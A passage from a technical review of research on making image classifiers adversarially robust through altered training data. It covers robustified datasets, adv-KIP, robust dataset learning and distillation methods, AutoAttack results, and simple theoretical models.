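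No dataset can keep this sum useful while making every single value useless. As before, the usefulness of a sum is the total of its parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[y\sum_{i=1}^{400}x_i\Big]=\sum_{i=1}^{400}\mathbb{E}[\,y\,x_i\,]$$

If every term on the right were zero, the sum would be useless too. Images that contain the sum must also contain its parts, and training determines which of them a network uses. Adversarial training, unlike standard training, penalises a network that depends on a few of the values.

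Springer and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap in real images. They suggest that a robust feature might respond to a whole dog and a fragile one to the texture of its nose. The fragile feature looks meaningless when an attacker manipulates it, but unlike an artefact of the dataset, it still detects part of the dog.

They trained networks on relabelled datasets, in which only fragile features should help classify real photographs. They tested these networks on robustified CIFAR-10 test sets, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were separate, the networks should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. In the column headings, ε is the ℓ2 budget used to train the source model.

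| Network tested | Ordinary test set | ε = 0 | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.1% | 58.3% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial training (ε = 1/2) | 86.5% | 9.93% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Relabelled dataset, random targets | 46.8% | 38.8% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Relabelled dataset, fixed targets | 21.9% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The network trained on random targets scores more than twice the guessing rate on the robustified sets, possibly because the perturbations added slight robust features of the target class to its training images. Fixed targets control for this, since the robust features in those images point to the wrong class and should push accuracy below the 10% guessing rate. The network trained on fixed targets still scores slightly above guessing, at 12.8% to 14.3%. The result is clearer on ImageNet-9, a low-resolution,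 nine-class subset of ImageNet, where the corresponding scores are 21.8% to 24.4% and the guessing rate is about 11.1%.

However, if the search leaked some fragile features into the test sets, the networks could have used those, and the robust features need not contain any fragile parts. Either way, the images in the robustified dataset contain patterns that a network can use even if it has learned only from fragile features.

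The first two rows of the table show another, larger effect. The adversarially trained network does no better than guessing on images rewritten through a standard source model (ε = 0), while the standard network correctly classifies most images rewritten through a robust one. Standard networks respond to many of the patterns that robust networks use, but most of the patterns they use themselves don't affect robust networks.

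Attacks that transfer between networks show a similar effect. Springer and colleagues made adversarial examples aimed at a chosen wrong class and tried them on other networks with standard training. Examples made using a slightly robust network, trained at ε of about 1/16, succeeded far more often than those made using a standard network, which mostly failed. Changing the patterns that a slightly robust network uses also changes what standard networks predict, as expected from entanglement.

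### How much robust networks have in common

If all robust networks used the same features, any robust source model would put the same patterns into the images, and the distinction between purification and imitation would mostly disappear. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) proposed something close to this in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*.

One way to test whether networks use the same features is to rewrite images through one network and compare how that network and others represent the results. Haydn Jones explains the reason for rewriting them in *a better index of similarity*. For example, one network might detect cat ears and another cat tails. Ordinary photographs of cats usually contain both, so the two networks appear similar although they use different features. If a picture of a toucan is rewritten to match a cat as the first network represents it, the toucan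 should gain ears but no tail, and the second network will not respond to the change.

To compare representations, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

R and R′ are tables of the two networks' activations, with one row per image and each column shifted to average zero. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more similar representations. Nine standard architectures had an average similarity of 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and a much lower average on the rewritten images.

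Similarity on the rewritten images rose as the networks became more robust, even between different architectures. Jones and colleagues also found the one-way overlap between robust and standard networks, and took it as evidence of entanglement. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues independently developed the same kind of comparison in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks* (2022). They found that networks usually share less in their later layers, but that adversarially trained ones continue to share more there.

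*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) retested the agreement, which now looks less complete. It compared adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and two versions of ImageNet, using four measures of similarity. On rewritten images, robust networks again had more similar representations, and they also agreed more often about the class. On ordinary photographs, their predictions agreed less as robustness increased. For ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, three of the four measures showed no clear trend in how similar the representations were.

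One of their rewritten images weakly supports the purification explanation. The target was a fish against a dark background, and two robust networks with different architectures both added its fins and texture to the starting image but left out the background, as a filter for shared robust features should. The similarities were still far from complete, so images made with one robust source probably also contain patterns that another would not have produced.

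Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the robust networks' disagreement on ImageNet to the final classifier. When they replaced it with a newly trained one, the networks agreed more often but lost some accuracy and robustness. The rewriting search never uses the source model's final classifier, so the model's peculiarities can't enter the images through it, though they may enter through the representation layer. The retest compares only adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't show how much a new network would learn from the rewritten images.

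### Fragile data or fragile training

Li and colleagues think the data are not the only source of vulnerability, so they conclude that a defence must also change how the model learns.

Crawford and colleagues disagree with part of this. They argue that the new network isn't using robust features, so its low robustness doesn't show that a network using them would still be weak. A feature depends on how a network processes an image as well as on the image itself. Since robust features contain useful fragile ones, standard training on a robustified dataset can't force a network to learn the robust combination. They blame the low robustness on the attempt to put features into a dataset. Their scores at 8/255 support this view, because most successful attacks altered shared features.

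The practical difference between the two positions is small. If the same images allow both a robust solution and a fragile one, the training method determines which one the network finds, so Li and colleagues are right that training is part of the cause. The images matter too, since the robustified dataset did better than the non-robust control. Crawford and colleagues add a reason why the images can't make a network robust on their own.

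The near-total loss of robustness under self-supervised learning is weaker support for the broader conclusion than it first appears. The robustified images in that experiment came from an ℓ∞-trained source model, and even ordinary supervised training on them gave only 3.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, so there was little robustness to lose. In two of the three cases, Li and colleagues also changed the architecture, using a small vision transformer for masked-image modelling and a U-Net for diffusion. Only contrastive learning used the same ResNet-18 as supervised training.

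### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful missing experiment would vary the architectures of the source model and the new network independently, using the same training recipe and testing every network with AutoAttack. After allowing for how well each architecture learns in general, robustness should be similar for every pairing if the new networks rely on purified features, but higher for matching pairs if they imitate the source model. Existing studies cover only parts of this experiment. The 2019 check with other architectures came without figures, the four small networks tested with AutoAttack had useless gradients, and Crawford and colleagues used only one architecture per dataset.

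Another experiment would train several robust source models separately and rewrite each training image using one of them, chosen at random. Features that all the sources share would appear throughout the dataset, while traces of any one source would appear in only a fraction of the images. If a network trained on this mixture were as robust as one trained on images from a single source, imitation of one source model could not be the main cause of the robustness.

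An easier test would not require a new training set. The 2019 network withstood attacks better on test images rewritten through its own source model than on ordinary ones. If purification explains its robustness, it should have a similar advantage on test images rewritten through a different, equally robust network, whereas the advantage should be smaller if imitation does. Researchers could also check whether the new network's mistakes on ordinary photographs match its source model's mistakes more often than they match those of other robust networks.

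## Datasets optimised for robustness without a robust source model

Another way to test the imitation explanation is to build a training set without using an adversarially trained network. If a new classifier trained on that set is robust, it can't have inherited its robustness from a robust source model. Two groups tried this in 2022. Both adjusted the pixels of the training images, much as training normally adjusts weights, until a predictor fitted to those images resisted attack. One method failed almost completely under AutoAttack at the standard budget, while the other gave moderate robustness at smaller budgets.

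Both methods still require adversarial attacks, but the researchers compute them while making the dataset. Anyone who trains on the finished images needs only the ordinary loss.

### adv-KIP: adjusting images through a formula

To improve a training image, researchers need to know how a change to one of its pixels would change the trained network. For an ordinary network, an exact answer means following the change through thousands of training steps. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis and colleagues avoid this by using kernel regression, which gives the trained predictor in a single formula:

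$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

X is the set of training images and Y is their labels. K(x, X) is the list of similarities between a new image x and each training image, and K(X, X) is the table of similarities among the training images. The prediction for x is a weighted sum of the similarities in K(x, X), with weights that make the formula reproduce every training label exactly.

They measure similarity with the neural tangent kernel. With this kernel, the formula gives the predictions of an infinitely wide neural network after training with very small steps, so they had reason to hope that images optimised for the formula would also work for real networks.

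Their algorithm, adv-KIP, works as follows:

1. Draw a starting set of images and labels from the original training set.
2. Draw a batch of target images from the original training set, to stand in for test images.
3. Attack the target images with PGD, using the formula as the classifier.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked target images, and change the images and labels of the starting set slightly to lower it.
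5. Repeat from step 2 until accuracy under attack stops rising on held-out images.

The two-value dataset from the earlier section shows how this can remove a fragile feature. There, each image is x = (y, 0.2y), and the attacker can change each value by up to 0.3. Suppose the similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their values, and the training set is a single image (1, t) with the label +1. For a target image (1, 0.2), the lowest prediction the attacker can force is

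$$\frac{0.7-0.1t}{1+t^2} \qquad (t\ge 0).$$

The original image has t = 0.2, which gives 0.654. The best possible result is 0.7, at t = 0, so Step 4 pushes t, the fragile value, towards zero. This step doesn't need a robust model because the attack identifies the fragile value.

The same example also shows a less useful way to lower the loss. If the training image is (0.7, 0), the lowest prediction rises from 0.7 to 1, which matches the label. But this only makes all the outputs larger without changing their signs, so the classifier is no more robust than before.

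### Results for the formula and for real networks

Tsilivis and colleagues tested adv-KIP on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The table shows results for the formula itself. A "convolutional" or "fully connected" kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network of that type.

| Dataset and budget | Kernel | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
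|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 | 96.31% | 76.62% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | fully connected, 7 layers | 30,000 | 97.21% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | fully connected, 3 layers | 40,000 | 60.14% | 36.30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 1.0 | fully connected, 3 layers | 40,000 | 59.84% | 29.63% |

In a similar experiment on MNIST with a three-layer fully connected kernel, accuracy under attack rose from 0.07% with the original images to 42.94% with the optimised ones, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The improvement depends on step 3. An older algorithm, KIP, runs a similar loop without the attack, and its datasets gave at most 2.5% accuracy even under a single-step attack.

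The kernel results are upper limits on robustness, because they come from PGD with ten steps or fewer rather than AutoAttack. Tsilivis and colleagues also found that the gradient of the kernel predictor shrank as adv-KIP optimised the data, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to the attack losing useful gradients.

They then gave real networks standard training on the optimised CIFAR-10 images:

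| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps (ℓ∞ 8/255) | AutoAttack (ℓ∞ 8/255) | AutoAttack (ℓ2 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% | 7.48% |
| AlexNet | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% | 19.27% |
| VGG11 | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% | 31.41% |
| ResNet20 | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.69% |

The simple CNN appears to be one of the most robust networks in the literature on altered training data when tested with PGD, but it misclassifies every test image under AutoAttack at the same budget. The same happened on MNIST, where a small convolutional network had about 97% accuracy under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack, compared with 88.77% under AutoAttack after adversarial training.

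The four networks showed these same symptoms of obfuscated gradients after training on robustified images. Since adv-KIP uses no robust source model, the false robustness can't come from one.

The results in the last column are more encouraging. At ℓ2 0.25, VGG11 keeps 31.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.33% when the same group trained it on the published 2019 images. AlexNet keeps 19.27%, compared with 8.11%. These two networks did better with images made without a robust source model than with images made with one, but the other two, the simple CNN and ResNet20, did worse.

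Tsilivis and colleagues also tried to repair the method. In step 3 they replaced the usual classification loss with one based on class scores, which is similar to AutoAttack's loss and unaffected by extreme confidence. The simple CNN still scored 0.00% at 8/255 and VGG11 only 2.11%, so a better attack during data optimisation is evidently not enough. A different loss in step 4, which balances clean and robust accuracy, raised VGG11 to 3.58%.

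### Three nested problems

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, put a real network inside the loop. They look for a set of images X′ = {x′₁, …, x′ₙ} that solves

$$\min_{X'}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta(X'),\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i\big), \quad \theta(X')=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x'_i,y_i).$$

The right-hand part is standard training on the new images, which produces the weights θ(X′). The maximum is an attack on that network using the original images, and the outer minimum changes the new images to make the attack less successful. The labels stay fixed.

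Solving this exactly would mean training a network from start to finish for every small change to the images, and storing every step of that training. Wu and colleagues replace the full training run with one gradient step from the current weights:

$$\theta' = \theta - \gamma\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)$$

The new images begin as copies of the originals. In each round, the network takes one training step on a batch of new images, and PGD attacks the matching originals. Each pixel value in the new images then moves by half a level on the 0–255 brightness scale, in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked originals.

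The chain rule shows what this last change does. Let g be the gradient of the loss under attack with respect to the weights, measured at θ′ and held fixed. Then the effect of one new image on that loss is

$$\nabla_{x'_i} L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta') = -\frac{\gamma}{n}\,\nabla_{x'_i}\big[\,g\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)\,\big].$$

To lower the loss under attack, the algorithm has to raise the product in brackets, which it can do by aligning the new image's ordinary training gradient with g, the gradient that adversarial training would follow. A network later trained in the ordinary way on these images should therefore move in roughly the same direction as under adversarial training.

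The method only partly tests the imitation explanation. It starts without a robust network to imitate, but the network inside the loop may become robust as the images improve. The finished images might then contain traces of that network's training.

The method also doesn't keep the starting images independent of their labels, which was essential in the 2019 procedure. Fragile patterns from the original photographs remain unless changing them helps against the attack. Wu and colleagues prove that the exact optimum removes the influence of such patterns in a simple linear model, but there is no such guarantee for the one-step approximation used on real photographs.

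### Results under AutoAttack

Wu and colleagues compared their dataset with several others, using ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. All figures except the two with an asterisk are robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Training images | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28% | 0.02% | 9.85% | 0.04% |
| Adversarial examples for a robust classifier | 10.51% | 0.21% | 11.68% | 0.39% |
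| Adversarial examples for a standard classifier | 48.21% | 17.86% | 47.05% | 21.33% |
| Published robustified dataset (2019) | 36.36% | 14.56% | 48.20%* | 21.85%* |
| Optimised dataset | 54.74% | 26.79% | 59.52% | 27.35% |

The optimised dataset does best in every column, but clean accuracy is between 85% and 87%, compared with 93.23% for the original images. The result at ℓ∞ 2/255 was consistent across ten repetitions, which averaged 54.37% with a standard deviation of 0.71 points.

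The two figures with an asterisk are PGD results that Wu and colleagues copied from Ilyas and colleagues without rerunning the test. Wu and colleagues describe their 59.52% as beating the earlier 48.20% "in the same setting", but the attack, the network and its training all differed. The difference in attacks favours the 2019 dataset, because AutoAttack would probably have lowered its score, so Wu and colleagues' lead may be larger than it looks.

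They did run AutoAttack on models trained on the published 2019 images, under the two ℓ∞ budgets. The 14.56% robust accuracy at 4/255 is another sign that those images can produce some real robustness.

They also tested TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. Their main results for it use ten-step PGD because AutoAttack takes so much computation, but they ran AutoAttack at two budgets. Under AutoAttack, the optimised dataset gave 15.71% at ℓ∞ 2/255 and 34.72% at ℓ2 0.25, compared with 0.01% and 1.6% for the original images. PGD had given 25.43% and 39.55%, overstating robustness by about ten and five points respectively. These gaps weaken the PGD results, but they are far less severe than the collapse of adv-KIP.

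The main reservation is that Wu and colleagues don't train a network on the new images alone. They fine-tune a classifier, meaning they continue training it on the new images after it has had standard training on the original photographs. The fine-tuning involves no attacks. The starting classifier has almost no robustness, so it can't be the source of the 59.52%. But the experiment doesn't show that the new images would make a network robust if it were trained on them from random weights.

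The images might also work only for networks similar to the one used to optimise them. To check this, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50 on images made with a ResNet-18, and on MNIST they used networks with different starting weights. They report that the robustness carried over in both cases, which is evidence against the images depending on the peculiarities of one set of weights.

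### Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples

A much simpler idea is to attack every training image once, keep its correct label, and use standard training on the results. Adversarial training differs mainly in recomputing the attacks as the network changes. Wu and colleagues included two datasets of images attacked once in their comparison.

One dataset came from attacks on an adversarially trained classifier, and it hardly helped. The fine-tuned network scored 11.68% at ℓ2 0.25, compared with 9.85% for original images, and 0.39% at ℓ2 0.5. Wu and colleagues illustrate the reason with a two-dimensional sketch. The attack moves points towards the robust classifier's boundary, and a new classifier can separate the moved points with a different boundary that is not robust.

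The other dataset came from attacks on a standard classifier, and it worked surprisingly well. The fine-tuned network scored 47.05% at ℓ2 0.25 under AutoAttack, close to the 48.20% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD. Fixed adversarial examples can therefore be useful training data, depending on which network the attack targeted.

The distinction between robust and non-robust features may explain this, though nobody has tested that here. A robust classifier makes little use of fragile patterns such as the checkerboard in the earlier example, so an attack on it mostly leaves them intact, and they still predict the labels. An attack on a standard classifier changes those patterns so that they indicate the wrong class. A network fine-tuned on the resulting images would probably learn to stop relying on them. It would also lose a useful clue about ordinary photographs, and its clean accuracy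 did fall, to between 80% and 85%.

If this is right, it supports the purification explanation, because the improvement comes from spoiling fragile patterns, without a robust model. But if Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same classifier they had attacked, the experiment is close to a single round of adversarial training with every attack computed in advance. Training a newly initialised network on the same images would show how much of the robustness comes from the data.

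### Why the two methods fare so differently

At ℓ∞ 4/255, networks trained on adv-KIP images score between 0.00% and 6.20% under AutoAttack, while the network fine-tuned on Wu and colleagues' images scores 26.79%. Both groups also tested the published 2019 images with the same attack and budget, so those images can serve as a common reference for checking whether better images alone explain the gap.

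| Training images | Small networks, trained from scratch | ResNet-18, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Published robustified dataset (2019) | 0.05% to 4.65% | 14.56% |
| adv-KIP | 0.00% to 6.20% | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues' optimised dataset | not tested | 26.79% |

The 2019 images gave the fine-tuned ResNet-18 at least three times as much robustness as they gave any of the small networks, so much of the difference between the two methods seems to come from the networks and their training. The images also matter, since the optimised dataset is 12 points better than the 2019 one with the same fine-tuning.

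The following explanation is conjecture. The long training runs of Tsilivis and colleagues, without data augmentation, gave their networks plenty of time to become overconfident. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for at most ten minutes, with random shifts, mirroring and a penalty on large weights. Their fine-tuning may have ended before false robustness could develop, and the augmentation may have added some real robustness, as it did in the retest with a ResNet-18.

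The attacks used to make the data could also matter. In adv-KIP, the attacks target a formula that describes an infinitely wide, mostly fully connected network. A small convolutional network may have other weaknesses, which the optimised images don't correct. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, attacked the same kind of network they later tested.

Exchanging the two datasets would fill the table's empty cells, and neither experiment would need much computation. If adv-KIP images gave about 15% or more after fine-tuning, the training recipe would account for most of the failure in the original experiment.

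### Robustness in very small datasets

Since 2024, most work on this problem has been in dataset distillation, which produces training sets of only a few images per class. Robust dataset distillation also requires networks trained on the small set to resist attack. These experiments need ordinary distillation as the control because it already provides some robustness. *DD-RobustBench* (2024), a benchmark for distilled datasets, found that networks trained on distilled sets were generally more robust than networks trained on the original data, and that smaller distilled sets often gave more robustness than larger ones.

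This result is less impressive than it sounds. A network trained on ten images makes little use of image detail, so an attacker has less to exploit. With ten classes, random guessing already gives 10% accuracy.

Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, avoid computing attacks. Their method, GUARD, trains a source model on the original images with an extra penalty:

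$$\ell_R(x) = \ell(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2$$

Here ℓ is the usual loss and z is the direction in which it rises fastest. The penalty is large if the gradient changes a lot over a short distance h, so it discourages a loss that curves sharply upwards near a training image. Small sets of images are then generated from this model.

On ImageNette, which consists of ten easy ImageNet classes, training on 50 GUARD images per class gave 42.47% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 12.91% for the same distillation method without the penalty. But the attack could change each pixel value by only one brightness level (an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255). On the full ImageNet, the figures were 7.03% and 0.47%.

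The ImageNette results are harder to trust because GUARD's accuracy with 100 images per class was higher under AutoAttack (64.84%) than under PGD (57.50%). AutoAttack includes improved forms of PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should rarely be higher. The two attacks may not have been run with comparable settings.

GUARD's final training also differs from standard training, because the images carry soft labels, which are class probabilities from a trained model. The new network therefore partly learns to reproduce that model's outputs, as in knowledge distillation. Although GUARD's source model has had no adversarial training, it has had training intended to make it robust. But a robust source model is not enough to make the images useful. When Xue and colleagues used an adversarially trained source model in the same procedure, with ten images per class, clean accuracy fell from 42.42% to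 12.81%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 9.96%, no better than guessing.

Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, record a network's weights at intervals during adversarial training, then optimise a small set of images so that ordinary training steps on them move a network from one recorded set of weights to a later one. Matching the recorded weights directly failed because they changed too abruptly. With ten images per class, it gave 4.80% accuracy under ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ 4/255, slightly worse than the 5.55% from ordinary distillation. Smoothing the recorded weights with a running average raised accuracy to 11.85%.

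The final training here is standard, with new networks starting from random weights and training for 500 epochs without attacks. With 50 images per class, they reach 62.86% clean accuracy and 10.72% under PGD, compared with at most 4.27% under PGD for six ordinary distillation methods. This is a clear improvement, but 10.72% is still about what random guessing would score.

Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack only for sets with one image per class, where their method scored 12.21%. In the same test, the ordinary method scored 8.21% under AutoAttack and 6.48% under PGD. Again, the AutoAttack score should be the lower of the two, because AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack.

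*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents C²R, the most recent of these methods. C²R attacks images during distillation and concentrates on those that end up misclassified or closest to being misclassified. It also encourages the network to represent an image and its attacked version similarly, and to keep different classes apart. The table compares C²R under AutoAttack with D⁴M, a distillation method that generates images with a diffusion model and isn't designed for robustness. All attack budgets are ℓ∞.

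| Images per class | Method | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D⁴M | 23.39% | 14.75% | 7.88% | 1.93% |
| 1 | C²R | 35.04% | 24.10% | 21.20% | 13.36% |
| 50 | D⁴M | 69.81% | 43.00% | 21.77% | 3.50% |
| 50 | C²R | 64.73% | 40.67% | 22.49% | 3.56% |

With one image per class, C²R is much better at every budget. With 50, it is less than a point ahead at 2/255 and behind at 1/255, and its clean accuracy is five points lower. Li, Ma and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8 points in robust accuracy over other methods, but with 50 images per class almost none of that gain remains under AutoAttack. They define the task as using standard training for the final network, though the network inside the distillation loop receives adversarial examples.

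Wu and colleagues also made a smaller version of their dataset, with 500 CIFAR-10 images per class. Training on it gave 37.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 83.26% clean accuracy, far better than C²R with 50 images per class. However, the set was ten times as large, and the network had already learned the classes from all the original photographs, so the small set only had to add robustness.

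### Cost compared with adversarial training

Wu and colleagues' dataset took about two hours to make on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning each network took at most ten minutes. By their figures, adversarial training takes more than a day on the same hardware. Producing ten robust networks would therefore take less than four hours instead of more than ten days, not counting the standard training that each network needs first.

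But the comparison is between networks with quite different levels of robustness. Under AutoAttack at ℓ2 0.5, their network scores 27.35%, whereas the adversarially trained network that Croce and Hein tested scores 69.24%. A round of their algorithm also can't take less computation than an iteration of ordinary adversarial training on the same network, because both include a ten-step attack and their algorithm then has to compute the change to the images. It must save time by running far fewer rounds, starting from a network that can already classify photographs. A fairer comparison would be with two hours of adversarial fine-tuning from the same starting point, which they don't report.

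The kernel in adv-KIP requires a table of similarities between pairs of training images, which has 1.6 billion entries for 40,000 images. Tsilivis and colleagues used only fairly shallow kernels because deeper ones were too computationally demanding.

Among the distillation methods, GUARD saves the most computation. Xue and colleagues measured it at 0.007 seconds per iteration, compared with 2.198 seconds for adversarial training inside the same procedure. C²R reuses old attacks when possible, which makes it 1.4 times as fast as it would be with ordinary PGD but lowers robust accuracy by about 0.2 points. Lai and colleagues' method requires adversarial training before distillation, so it saves computation only for people who later train on the finished images.

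## What theory says about changing the data alone

A network trained on altered images may be fragile because the images still contain fragile patterns, or because standard training found a fragile solution even without such patterns. These causes are hard to distinguish on CIFAR-10, where nobody can list the patterns. Researchers can separate them in a mathematical model, where they specify every pattern and training step. In some of these models, changing the data is enough to make standard training robust. In others, standard training produces a fragile network even though a robust one would fit the same data.

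### A model in which changing the data works

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used a simple model to prove that robustness can cost accuracy. In the version that Wu and colleagues adopt, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each "image" has d + 1 values:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu y,\,1)\;\text{ for } i = 2,\dots,d+1$$

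The strong coordinate, x₁, equals the label y with probability p. Each of the d weak coordinates has mean μy and standard deviation 1, where μ is small.

With d = 10,000, μ = 0.04 and p = 0.97, the sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51.6% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak coordinates reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.04y. That mean is four standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.997% of the time.

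An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08 can shift every weak coordinate by 0.08 towards the wrong label. The shift is small compared with each coordinate's natural variation, but their average now centres on −0.04y and is wrong 99.997% of the time. The same attack only moves the strong coordinate from 1 to 0.92, so its sign doesn't change.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 0.02 | ℓ∞ 0.04 | ℓ∞ 0.08 |
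|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak coordinates | 99.997% | 97.7% | 50% | 0.003% |
| Strong coordinate only | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The most accurate classifier for unattacked data uses both kinds of coordinate, but the weak ones determine its answer in almost every case. They contribute an average of 32 in log-odds towards the correct label, while the strong coordinate contributes at most ln(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5. Adding the strong coordinate cuts the error rate on unattacked data from about 32 per million to about 10 per million. It gives almost no protection against the attack at 0.08, which still makes the combined classifier wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

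Now suppose someone replaces the weak coordinates in the training data with noise that is independent of the label. The best classifier for the new data uses only the strong coordinate. It scores 97% on the original test data, both clean and under any ℓ∞ attack with a budget below 1, even though it was trained without attacks. The change lowers clean accuracy by about three points and also slightly lowers accuracy under very weak attacks, with budgets below about 0.021.

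The 2019 search would make almost the same change if the source model used only the strong coordinate, as in the earlier two-value example.

### The guarantee for an optimised dataset

Wu and colleagues prove two results about this model. The learner is a linear support vector machine, which chooses a weight vector w to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;1-y\,w^{\top}x\}\big]+\lambda\|w\|_2^2 .$$

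They first show that the original data lead to a fragile classifier. If μ ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, the best w gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 0.2% robust accuracy at any ℓ∞ budget of at least 2μ. The example above meets both conditions exactly, since 4/√10,000 is 0.04.

The proof shows that the weak coordinates all get the same weight, and that the strong one gets less than √d times as much. In the example, √d is 100. Measured in units of the weak weight, the weak coordinates add up to an average of 400 in favour of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 100. The attack turns the 400 into −400, and the strong coordinate can add back at most 100. The average total is therefore −300 or lower, which is at least three standard deviations on the wrong side.

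They also show that if the budget ε is at least μ but below 1, a support vector machine trained on the distribution that minimises the loss under attack gives zero weight to every weak coordinate. Its clean and robust accuracies on the original distribution are both p. One suitable dataset keeps x₁ as it is and sets every weak coordinate to 1. The exact minimum can also require rescaling x₁, but this doesn't change any predictions. The argument extends to weak coordinates with other symmetric distributions.

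The guarantee assumes a linear learner and a separate coordinate for the reliable signal. It also assumes unlimited data, because the loss is an average over the whole distribution.

The last assumption matters because an attacker can exploit the chance agreements between all 10,000 noise coordinates and the label at once. With 50,000 training examples, each agreement is typically only 0.0045, which looks negligible on its own.

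A simple classifier weights each coordinate by its average agreement with the label in the training set. The strong coordinate gets a weight of 0.94. The noise coordinates get tiny weights, but their absolute values add up to about 36, so an attack of 0.08 on each can shift the score by about 2.9. Clean accuracy is about 95%, but accuracy under this attack is close to zero. If the classifier were trained on a million examples, its accuracy under the same attack would be about 96%.

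Setting the weak coordinates to a constant avoids this problem, because a constant cannot agree with the labels by chance if both labels are equally common. Real robustified images contain leftovers from random photographs, which are more like the noise than like a constant. Chance agreement could therefore be one reason data augmentation more than doubled robust accuracy in one of the retests, since random shifts and mirroring break up coincidences between particular pixels and labels. That experiment did not test this explanation.

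### How the spread of the data affects robustness

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a related model in which the two classes are normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Standard training estimates μ and Σ correctly and classifies an input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the data hardly vary, so a small change in such a direction counts as strong evidence.

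They calculate how much an attacker can raise the loss when larger changes carry a penalty of strength C. In d dimensions, the increase is

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d .$$

For a fixed total variance, this increase is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. For example, with C = 1 and a variance of 3 in each of two directions, the increase is 2.5. If the variances are 4.5 and 1.5, the total is the same but the increase is about 8.7. Here too, the vulnerability of standard training depends entirely on the data, so changing the data could reduce it.

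In both models so far, robustness requires sacrificing some clean accuracy, because the fragile directions improve it. Ilyas and colleagues also present a two-dimensional distribution for which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss, however, produces a different classifier that is accurate but fragile.

In a version with more dimensions, let the strong value equal y, and let 400 weak values each equal 0.05y. The attacker can change every value by 0.2. Gradient descent from zero weights gives each value a weight proportional to its size, so the score for the correct label is 1 + 400 × 0.05² = 2. The attack can lower this score by 0.2 × (1 + 400 × 0.05) = 4.2, so it always succeeds. A classifier that used only the strong value would still have a score of 0.8 after the attack.

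This example shows that standard training can miss a robust classifier even when one fits the training data perfectly. It does not rule out fixing this by changing the data, because the fragile signal has its own coordinates and an editor could remove it. Removing the fragile signal is much harder when it shares directions with the robust one.

### Small impurities in every neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study data of that kind. They build each image from a small selection of patterns:

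$$x = Mz + \xi, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(\langle w^*, z\rangle)$$

The columns of M are d patterns at right angles to one another, and z lists how much of each pattern the image contains. Only about k of the d entries of z are non-zero. ξ is noise, and w* gives every pattern similar influence on the label. The learner is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold.

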